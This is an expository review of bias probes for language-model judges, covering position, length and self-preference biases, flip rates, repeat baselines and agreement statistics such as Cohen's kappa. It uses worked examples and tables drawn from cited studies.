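# Bias probes for model judges: which failures can be measured without human labels

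## Model judges, human labels and bias probes

A model judge is a language model used to assess the output of other language models. A judge consists of the model, its prompt, its rubric (the written standard it applies) and its settings, so changing any of these makes a different judge. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, filter training data and decide whether an answer is good enough to pass. Their main attraction is that they cost less than human marking. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it cannot mark an essay or a piece of advice. Older metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text miss many qualities, such as fluency and coherence. People can do the marking, but Li, Dong and colleagues note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) that human annotation takes too much time and money to scale.

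### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging, the model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Suppose the question is why bread dough rises. Answer A explains in two sentences that yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles. Answer B is twice as long and gives the same explanation, but wrongly says the gas is oxygen, so a sound judge picks A.

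In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single output. Suppose a newspaper reports that the town library will close for repairs from March to June, and a model's summary says March to July. The rubric runs from 1 (unfaithful to the article) to 5 (fully faithful), and the judge gives the summary a 4. Whether 4 is right depends on how heavily the rubric counts one wrong month, so the correct score is harder to settle than the correct choice in the bread pair.

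In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. The two methods can also disagree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. A judge may also prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. These inconsistencies can be detected without knowing which output is better.

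### What a human label supplies

A human reference label is a person's verdict on an item, which the tester treats as the right answer when checking the judge. It is useful because it comes from outside the judge. The tester can check the judge's own verdicts for consistency, but those verdicts provide no independent evidence of the right answers.

Human labels are also measurements, and sometimes poor ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces how "fluency" was measured in studies that used SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had model judges score the summaries on scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a new definition of fluency and in one case with none. Measuring agreement between judge and label then means partly comparing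 answers to two different questions, and human panels also disagree among themselves.

The simplest score is raw agreement (p_o), the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because raw agreement depends on how lopsided the labels are.

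Take a person and a judge who each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail, and suppose that each passes 90. They agree on 82 passes and 2 fails, so p_o is 0.84. But two markers who handed out 90 passes each at random, without reading a word, would on average agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the answers. This is the chance agreement, p_e. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible distance above chance the two markers have covered:

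κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both markers had passed 50 answers instead of 90 and still agreed on 84, p_e would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.68. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the person on 90 out of 100, compared with 84 for the judge in the example, but its kappa would be 0.

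*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because it can drop sharply on lopsided sets even when raw agreement is high, and gives other statistics instead. One of them, PABAK, in effect fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, which would raise the 0.11 above to 0.68. The choice of statistic depends on what the judge is for. If it is meant to catch failures, the lower figure is less misleading, since this judge caught two of the ten failures.

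The gap between raw agreement and kappa can also exaggerate the effect of chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks. On one of them, MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, which they attribute to chance agreement. But their raw agreement leaves out items that humans called a tie, while their kappa seems to count them. The best judge had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement were one third, as they assume, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77, so much of the gap probably comes from the ties.

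### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when conditions that should not matter change. Validity is how well its verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. Both terms come from measurement theory, a branch of social science, where random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity.

A judge can be reliable without being correct. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick B in the bread pair, even though B has the wrong gas. It will pick B on every rerun and in either order, so it is perfectly reliable over both reruns and order, but wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer is reliable over reruns but not over order, so a claim of reliability means little unless the reader knows which condition the tester varied.

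A model judge can agree with itself almost perfectly and still be biased and inaccurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability (agreement with itself over repeated runs) of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest among the judges they reran. The same judge had a position bias of 0.192. This is the distance from one half of the share of wins that go to the first-shown answer, over pairs shown in both orders. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, its kappa (agreement with the labels, corrected for chance) was only 0.289. All these runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high agreement between reruns was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of good judgement.

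Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly steady but measures nothing. They tested model judges on edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording or layout and should not have affected the verdict, while others should have changed it because they made the claim broader or more confident, for instance by deleting a hedge. Across seven judges, compared at a matched level of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A judge that never changed its verdict would score 100% and 0%. The experiment still needed human annotators to establish which edits changed the correct verdict.

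A judge's validity also depends on its use, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLJ Cards*, where they criticize the habit of citing an old validation study for a new task. Results from Norman and colleagues support this. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### The 2023 origin of the probes

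A bias probe changes or selects a judge's inputs in a known way and looks for a pattern of verdicts that a sound judge would not show. Most of the probes now in use go back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and is best known for a finding about human labels. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues also ran several tests that used no human votes. Theirs was not the only early study, and they cite concurrent work on model judges. The models they tested are long obsolete, so their test designs are now more useful than their numerical results.

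The order test used two GPT-3.5 answers to each first-turn question. Three judges compared each pair, then compared it again with the order swapped. Swapping the order doesn't change which answer is better, so when a judge's two verdicts conflict, at least one must be wrong. These conflicts give a lower bound on the judge's error. The padding test used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased items were inserted before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

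| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first answer | Failed the padding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The order test was severe because it compared two answers from the same model, which even people often find hard to tell apart. Bias rates on ordinary pairs could well be lower. The test also initially mixed the effect of position with the effect of the assistants' names. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and its bias shifted to the second answer, so part of its apparent bias toward the first position had been a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

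When shown pairs of identical answers, every judge returned a tie every time, including the two that later failed the padding test on 21 of 23 items. The identical-answer test is still usable, but passing it does not show that a judge will pass other bias tests or be useful on its target task. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a study that met every threshold on identical pairs but missed both of its strict thresholds for usefulness on the target task.

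Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Unlike the others, this comparison needed human votes as a baseline. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they did not make this their default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

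Current tools automate the same idea. *MAWILE* (2026) presents an audit program that first reruns a judge on unaltered items to measure how much its verdicts vary on their own. The program then alters the prompt, the rubric or the answers. It checks that verdicts stay the same under some changes, which is an invariance test, and that they move in the expected direction under others.

### Three things people call "label-free"

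Checks that use no human labels differ a good deal in what they put in the labels' place.

Some probes need only the judge's outputs, such as rerunning an item, swapping the order of a pair, or computing reliability statistics taken from educational testing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a check of this kind as a first phase, before any comparison with humans. The evaluator varies the prompt, estimates what share of the variation in measured quality is real rather than estimation error, and accepts the judge if that share exceeds 0.7. Zhu (2026) objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that this share depends partly on how varied the scored answers are. Zhu's experiment shows that an outputs-only statistic can fail to reflect the judge's errors. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent the yes-or-no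 items on a checklist are with one another, was 0.522 on a judge's verdicts and 0.523 on verdicts with no errors. In simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how Zhu built the set of answers.

Other checks use constructed labels, which are right answers known from how the tester made the item. The error-free verdicts in Zhu's experiment were of this kind. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from parts, so it was known which of the ten claims on a checklist each answer contained. Many of the missing claims were replaced with a sentence on the same sub-topic that asserted something else. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. These error rates show which way the judge tends to err, and they could not have been computed from its outputs alone. Applying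 them to natural answers, which were not built this way, requires a further assumption. The padding test also uses a constructed label, but a less certain one, because it assumes that GPT-4 followed its instructions and added nothing new to the longer list.

The remaining checks use another model's verdicts as the reference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, relies on two reference judges and lists this dependence among the limitations of its results. Such verdicts come from outside the judge under test, but they can be wrong, and when both models make the same mistake, the check records a success. Experimenters sometimes call these verdicts "oracle labels", the same term they use for answer keys and code tests, even though these references differ greatly in quality.

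Five probes recur across this literature:

- The position probe swaps the order of two answers and counts how often the preferred answer changes, a share known as the flip rate.
- The verbosity probe lengthens an answer without improving it, or relates verdicts to length, to see whether the judge rewards words as such.
- The self-preference probe asks whether a judge favours answers that it, or a close relative, wrote, beyond what their quality warrants.
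- The central-tendency probe looks at the spread of pointwise scores for a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.
- The calibration probe compares the confidence a judge states with how often it is right, and so needs right answers from somewhere.

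## What a changed verdict proves about error

The reasoning behind the 2023 order test applies to any change that should not affect the correct verdict, such as rewording an answer or reversing a scoring scale. If the judge's verdict changes, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which. This conclusion holds only if the correct verdict really did stay the same.

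Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it on programs whose correct output nobody knows. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr generalize the idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If inputs are related by P, their correct answers must be related by Q. If a model's outputs on those inputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong. For the order swap, P is "the same two answers in opposite orders" and Q is "the same winner".

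Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change its value, so equivalent boards should get the same evaluation. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 such positions with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine whose evaluations no human player could have graded directly. The engine scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In 0.09% of the positions, or about 180, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, so at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25.

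### How much error a flip rate implies

Suppose that a judge must always pick a winner, that every pair has a true winner, and that a share f of the pairs flips when the order changes. On a flipped pair, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. On a steady pair, both verdicts are right or both are wrong. Let w be the share of all pairs on which the judge is steady and wrong. The average error over both orders is then

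e = f/2 + w, where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 − f

and therefore

f/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − f/2

If a judge gives two verdicts on each of 1,000 pairs and flips on 200 of them, those 200 pairs contribute 200 wrong verdicts and 200 right ones. The other 800 pairs contribute 1,600 verdicts, and the test doesn't measure how many of those are right. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 90% (1,800 of 2,000).

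The range of possible error rates is always centred on 50%, and its width is 1 − f, where f is the flip rate. A judge that flips on every pair has an error rate of exactly 50%, while one that never flips could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. Failing the probe therefore proves that a judge makes errors, but passing it proves almost nothing, since no flip rate can show that a judge does better than a coin toss. Even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't narrow the range, because the flip rate alone doesn't identify the error rate.

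Few people would expect the true error rate in the example to be near 90%, since a capable model is probably right on most pairs where its verdict doesn't change. But that expectation comes from experience with labelled items, not from the swap test. A developer could even bring the flip rate to zero without removing any bias toward the first position, by sorting the two answers alphabetically so that the judge always sees them in the same order. The lower end of the range is more useful. For example, a judge that flips on 20% of pairs while stating 95% confidence throughout must be overconfident.

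In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied similar reasoning to single claims by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must have made an error. A model that accepts only the false claim is also wrong, but its answers can't be told apart from correct ones without labels. They counted the pairs for which two models each accepted both claims. This count is a lower bound on the models' shared errors, and they proved that no better one is possible without labels.

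In tests on 15 open models, these contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Gorbett and colleagues point out that this share approaches zero for a system trained to answer opposite claims consistently, however often the system is wrong. Training a judge to pass a consistency probe can therefore remove the evidence of its errors without correcting them.

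### When the change is not harmless

The bound assumes that every pair has a winner. If two answers are equally good and the judge has to choose, either choice is acceptable, so a flip doesn't prove an error. If 150 of the 1,000 pairs are true ties, all 150 could be among the 200 flips, which leaves 50 certain errors in 2,000 verdicts, or 2.5% instead of 10%.

If the judge can also declare ties, and exactly one of the three verdicts is right for each pair, any change of verdict still proves at least one error, so the lower bound stays at f/2. But the upper bound rises to 100%, because a judge that moves from A to B on a tied pair is wrong both times. On a nearly tied pair, a reasonable person might accept both "A is better" and "tie", in which case a move between them is not an error.

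A changed verdict is weaker evidence of error after rewording than after swapping, because a paraphrase can alter the meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using ordinary language tasks such as question answering rather than judging. On average the models failed 18% of the tests, but when the researchers examined 937 of the apparent failures by hand, they found that only about 60% were real. A later article from the same group, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), describes causes of false failures, such as misspellings that turn one word into another and different outputs that are both acceptable. If the same 60% applied to the 200 flips above, the proven error would fall from 10% to 6%.

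Whether a change is harmless also depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Extra blank lines should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source, but they may reasonably affect one for professionalism. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers a fixed set of tests that alter layout, wording or length, along with rewrites that should reverse the verdict. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) paired seven of the harness's tests with five scoring criteria and found that the test did not suit the criterion in 10 of the 35 combinations.

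SANE itself is a program that writes new tests for each criterion. It breaks the premise into three parts and checks each separately:

- The planned change and its expected effect must suit the criterion. About 81% of the plans passed.
- The rewritten text must actually carry out the plan. About 71% of the texts written for suitable plans passed.
- The expected effect must hold for that particular text. About 99% of the remaining texts passed.

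Only 57% of the potential test cases met all three conditions. A majority vote of three GPT-5.2 runs decided which cases met them, so the premise depends on another model's judgement. Finding out how often that model was wrong would require human checks.

### Random variation and the repeat baseline

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the input has changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0, all through one cloud platform. On average, two runs of the same judge disagreed on between 0.13% of items (Claude Haiku 4.5) and almost 10% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user questions, the rate was 4.9%. The disagreements were concentrated on close calls. On the items where Gemini changed its verdict at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

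A changed verdict still proves an error on any pair with one true winner, even if the change is random, but random variation makes it harder to identify the cause. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts after an order swap and 5% when rerun with the order unchanged, the tester has found errors but no sign that position caused them.

The remedy is a repeat baseline. The tester runs the judge twice on the unaltered items and once on the altered ones, then compares the two rates of disagreement. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built this comparison into CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve listed biases. In CALM a language model makes most of the alterations, such as adding an invented citation to an answer or rewriting it in a fearful tone. For nine of the twelve biases, the result is a robustness rate (RR), the share of verdicts that stay the same after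 the change. The matching figure for a plain rerun is the consistency rate (CR):

RR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

CR = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ′]

Here yᵢ is the judge's original verdict on item i, ŷᵢ is its verdict after the change, yᵢ′ is its verdict on a second run without the change, and N is the number of items. The bracketed term is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. The judges ran at temperature 0.7, so some variation between runs was to be expected. The results below come from a set of preference questions, and the models are now obsolete.

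| Judge | Plain rerun (CR) | Told the writer's social group (RR) | Told that most people prefer one answer (RR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.638 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.610 |
| ChatGPT | 0.906 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.5% of its verdicts in the test of the writer's social group, but it changed almost exactly as many when the input stayed the same. Without that baseline, the social group would seem to have caused the changes. ChatGPT showed a real effect, with a robustness rate about 23 percentage points below its baseline. The baseline also has to come from the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo's consistency rate was 0.990 on factual questions, where one answer was clearly better, so a robustness rate of 0.9 would indicate an effect there but not on the preference questions.

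Equal consistency and robustness rates do not rule out a bias, however. The test of social groups used only 150 items, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points. The comparison can also miss a total bias. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers at random, so that two identical runs disagree half the time. If naming the writer's group makes the judge pick that writer's answer every time, the new verdict will still disagree with the original half the time, and the two rates will be equal. To catch this, the tester has to record how often the labelled answer wins, which in this case would rise from 50% to 100%.

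The direction of changes can also show that they aren't random. Two identical runs are interchangeable, so random changes between them should go equally often each way. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced typos, slang and missing punctuation into 3,822 short passages. Four judges had to decide whether each passage applied a stereotype to one of two people or to neither. At a realistic level of noise, the judges changed between 0.7% and 12.3% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of noise. Changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1, far too lopsided for random variation. But Ryu and colleagues describe their flip rate as a measure of stability, not correctness, and they did not check that each noisy passage kept its meaning.

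In two of CALM's other tests, a changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge was wrong to change it. One test adds a statement to the prompt that 90% of people prefer one answer. This doesn't change which answer is better, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts was wrong, but it may have been the first. Popular opinion is some evidence of quality, and a judge that used it to correct a mistake would lower its robustness rate. The other test changes an answer's emotional tone, which may itself change which answer is better. One of CALM's examples is an answer to a question about decimals that contains a lament about "the cruelty of reality", and many readers would think this made the answer worse. GPT-4-Turbo kept only 65.3% of its verdicts after such changes, but some of the new verdicts may have been right.

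### Biases that nobody listed

All these tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. A judge could pass every test on CALM's list and still favour, say, answers that open with a compliment. The choice of items also affects how many failures a test finds. In the chess study, a program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

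Ludwick and Hsiao provide some evidence that a short list is a poor guide. They ranked 11 judge models by how often each passed the tests for faithfulness, then compared the ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.100 for the fixed tests from Judge Reliability Harness and 0.852 for SANE's tests, which were written specifically for faithfulness. A well-chosen set of probes can therefore give some indication of which judges are better, at least for this criterion, but human labels were needed to find out which set was well chosen.

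Another approach infers what a judge favours from its verdicts. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected the preferences of three judges on more than 27,000 pairs of answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. A language model described each difference in words, and 18 of the 32 descriptions held up on new examples. For example, all three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility, while people disfavoured them.

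Researchers can find such a preference without human labels, but they need those labels to call it a bias. A preference for concrete answers might be sound, so Wedgwood and colleagues identify the suspicious cases by comparing the judges with people. Their list is also far from complete. The 32 differences predicted the judges' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods trained directly on the judges' choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of their 32 features had a reliable description. Much of what drives these judges' choices is therefore predictable but has not yet been reliably described.

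Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search with a second language model, called the teacher. The program starts with seven known biases and repeats a cycle of up to four rounds:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choice. Where it picks the worse answer, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further.
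3. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases, and the program merges those that overlap.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to appeal to each proposed bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

The program found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. One was a "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. On average, the rewrites raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

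This method doesn't require a complete list, but it still requires labels. The program needs labels showing which answer is worse, both to find mistakes and to confirm a bias, and the confirmation step uses those from JudgeBench. The standard for confirmation is also low. Any rise in the error rate is enough, so a harmless rewrite could qualify by chance.

Length may explain part of the effect. In a separate test on a Llama model, the rewrites raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise as evidence that length is not the whole cause. But cutting the answers may also have removed some of the material meant to trigger the bias, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect was due to length.

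The assumption that the rewrite is harmless can fail here too. To build a harder benchmark, the researchers collected 1,341 rewritten pairs where another model had apparently chosen the wrong answer in both orders. Human annotators removed 163 of them, about 12%, because the two answers came to the same result. When a rewrite accidentally makes the worse answer correct, a judge that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Faulty test cases therefore tend to be concentrated among the apparent failures, so those are the most important cases to check by hand.

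## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In a pairwise comparison, a biased judge favours either the first answer or the second. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, an early demonstration, Wang, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. By changing only the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions.

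Position bias is the failure best suited to measurement without human labels, because the tester fully controls the order of the answers and the order cannot affect which answer is better. Testing for length bias, by contrast, requires writing a longer answer, and the extra words may make it better or worse.

A simple model makes the advantage precise. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, treat each verdict as a noisy comparison, which in simplified form is

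P(first wins) = σ(a − b + κ)

Here a is how good the first-shown answer looks to the judge, b is the same for the second, and κ is the bonus for coming first (negative if the judge favors the second slot). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and the expression in brackets is the log-odds that the first slot wins. Swapping the answers changes those log-odds to b − a + κ. Adding the two log-odds cancels a and b and leaves 2κ, so with enough pairs a tester can estimate κ without knowing how good the answers are.

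Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons between fixed answers can't isolate a preference for length in this way, because each answer has the same length in both orders. For the same reason, a and b measure only apparent quality. They include the effect of any feature that makes the judge more likely to choose an answer, whether or not it makes the answer better.

### Flip rate and net bias

The flip rate and net bias summarize a judge's verdicts when it sees every pair in both orders. Net bias is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the first slot's share of the wins.

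Suppose a judge that must pick a winner sees 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20 of them. On each of the 80 steady pairs, the same answer wins once from each slot, so the first slot collects 80 of those 160 wins whatever the judge's taste. The 20 flipped pairs supply the other 40 wins:

- If the judge picks the first slot twice on 10 pairs and the second slot twice on the other 10, the first slot gets 20 more wins. Its total is 100 of 200, and the net bias is 0.
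- If the judge picks the first slot twice on all 20 pairs, the first slot gets 40 more wins. Its total is 120 of 200, or 0.6, and the net bias is 0.1.

In general, if f₁ is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and f₂ the share on which the second slot does, then

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

net bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

So for a judge that can't declare a tie, net bias never exceeds half the flip rate.

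Net bias and flip rate matter to different users. If a developer always puts the new system's answer first, a net bias of 0.1 toward the first slot gives that system about 60% of the wins against an equally good rival. Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average. The flip rate matters to someone who uses single verdicts to filter training data, because at a flip rate of 0.2, order decides the verdict on a fifth of the pairs even if the flips favor both slots equally.

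In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of flip separately. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian at nearly equal length, giving 1,200 pairs. Four judges had to choose a winner for each pair in both orders, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their counts.

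| Judge | Place of the article | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Flip rate | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
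| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b flipped its verdict on almost a quarter of pairs but had practically no net position bias. Some of those flips may be random, since its verdicts also vary between identical calls.

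The direction of the bias depended on the layout. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first slot when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after. A measurement of position bias therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a developer who rearranges the prompt has to measure it again.

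The bias can be almost entirely one-sided. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs from SummEval on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts after the two summaries swapped positions. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs. These split 68 to 38, and the rest fit neither pattern.

Position bias also affects pointwise judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes judges that favour a score because of its place in the rubric's list of options. A similar remedy is to present the options in several orders and combine the results.

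### Separating position from chance

A tester needs a repeat baseline to attribute flips to position rather than chance. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes this check as one of three measures, applied to 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. The formulas below come from the 2024 version of the paper.

Repetition stability (RS) is the average share of repeated runs that return the most common verdict:

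RS = (1/N) Σⱼ (maxₖ Cₖⱼ) / nⱼ

N is the number of prompts, nⱼ is the number of runs of prompt j, and Cₖⱼ is the number of those runs that returned verdict k. If a judge answers A nine times and B once on a prompt, its stability on that prompt is 0.9.

Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. For a judge that must pick a winner, PC is 1 minus the flip rate.

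Preference fairness (PF) measures direction. It runs from −1, when the first slot wins both times on every pair, to 1, when the second slot does, and 0 means no overall lean. Some earlier studies had counted each kind of flip as a share of all flips. Shi and colleagues object that a judge with one flip in 100 pairs would then look as one-sided as a judge that always picks the first slot. Their own score starts from

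PF_raw = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)

where p is the number of pairs that favour the first slot and r the number that favour the second. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

The weights in this formula cancel, because (r² − p²)/(r + p) equals r − p. After rescaling, PF is (r − p)/n for n pairs. In the example of 100 pairs, it is 0 when the flips split evenly and −0.2 when all 20 favour the first slot. For a judge that must choose, preference fairness therefore has twice the magnitude of the net bias, and its sign shows which slot the judge prefers, which net bias alone doesn't.

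Shi and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain the position bias they found. They also find that prompt length affects the bias only weakly, while the gap in quality between the two answers affects it strongly. Judges flip more often on pairs that are close in quality, so the flip rate depends on the test set as well as the judge, and a developer can make a judge look steadier by choosing pairs that differ more in quality.

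Two answers can be close in quality without being similar in wording. Zarei and colleagues compared flipped and steady pairs on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for steady pairs, too close to predict which pairs would flip. Zarei and colleagues think the judge falls back on position when it can't detect a difference in quality, but they had no independent measure of quality to test this.

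Repeated runs can serve as a baseline for a swap test only if they keep the order fixed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. That figure is unsuitable as a baseline because the order varied at random from run to run, so it reflects both chance and position bias.

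### What judges do with equal answers

When two answers are equally good and the judge may declare a tie, any choice between them is a false preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* splits these false preferences into parts. Show each pair in both orders, and one of four things happens:

- The same answer wins twice, a stable preference for its content.
- The same slot wins twice, a preference for position.
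- The judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, a one-sided commitment.
- The judge declares a tie both times.

Let S, P and O be the shares of pairs with the first three outcomes. The share of all verdicts that are false preferences is then

F = S + P + O/2

The last term is halved because only one of the two verdicts on such a pair names a winner.

The experiment used 60 pairs of differently worded answers that satisfied the same items on a five-item checklist. The three judges ran at temperature 0.

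| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders | False preferences (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.258 |

The two smaller judges have nearly the same overall rate, but for different reasons. Almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's false preferences come from position. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders on 27 pairs. A swap test would count these as successes, but if the answers were equal, all 27 were errors.

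A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders may be responding to a real difference in quality that the checklist missed. Such a difference can't explain why a judge would pick the same slot both times, because swapping the order puts a different answer in that slot.

The same judges also compared answers of unequal quality. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. When the gap was five requirements, all three always chose the better answer. So a judge can choose almost entirely by position when answers are equal and still choose correctly when one is much better. Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate judge when the gap was one requirement, almost never declared a tie. These results come from only ten tasks, too few to estimate how common these behaviors are.

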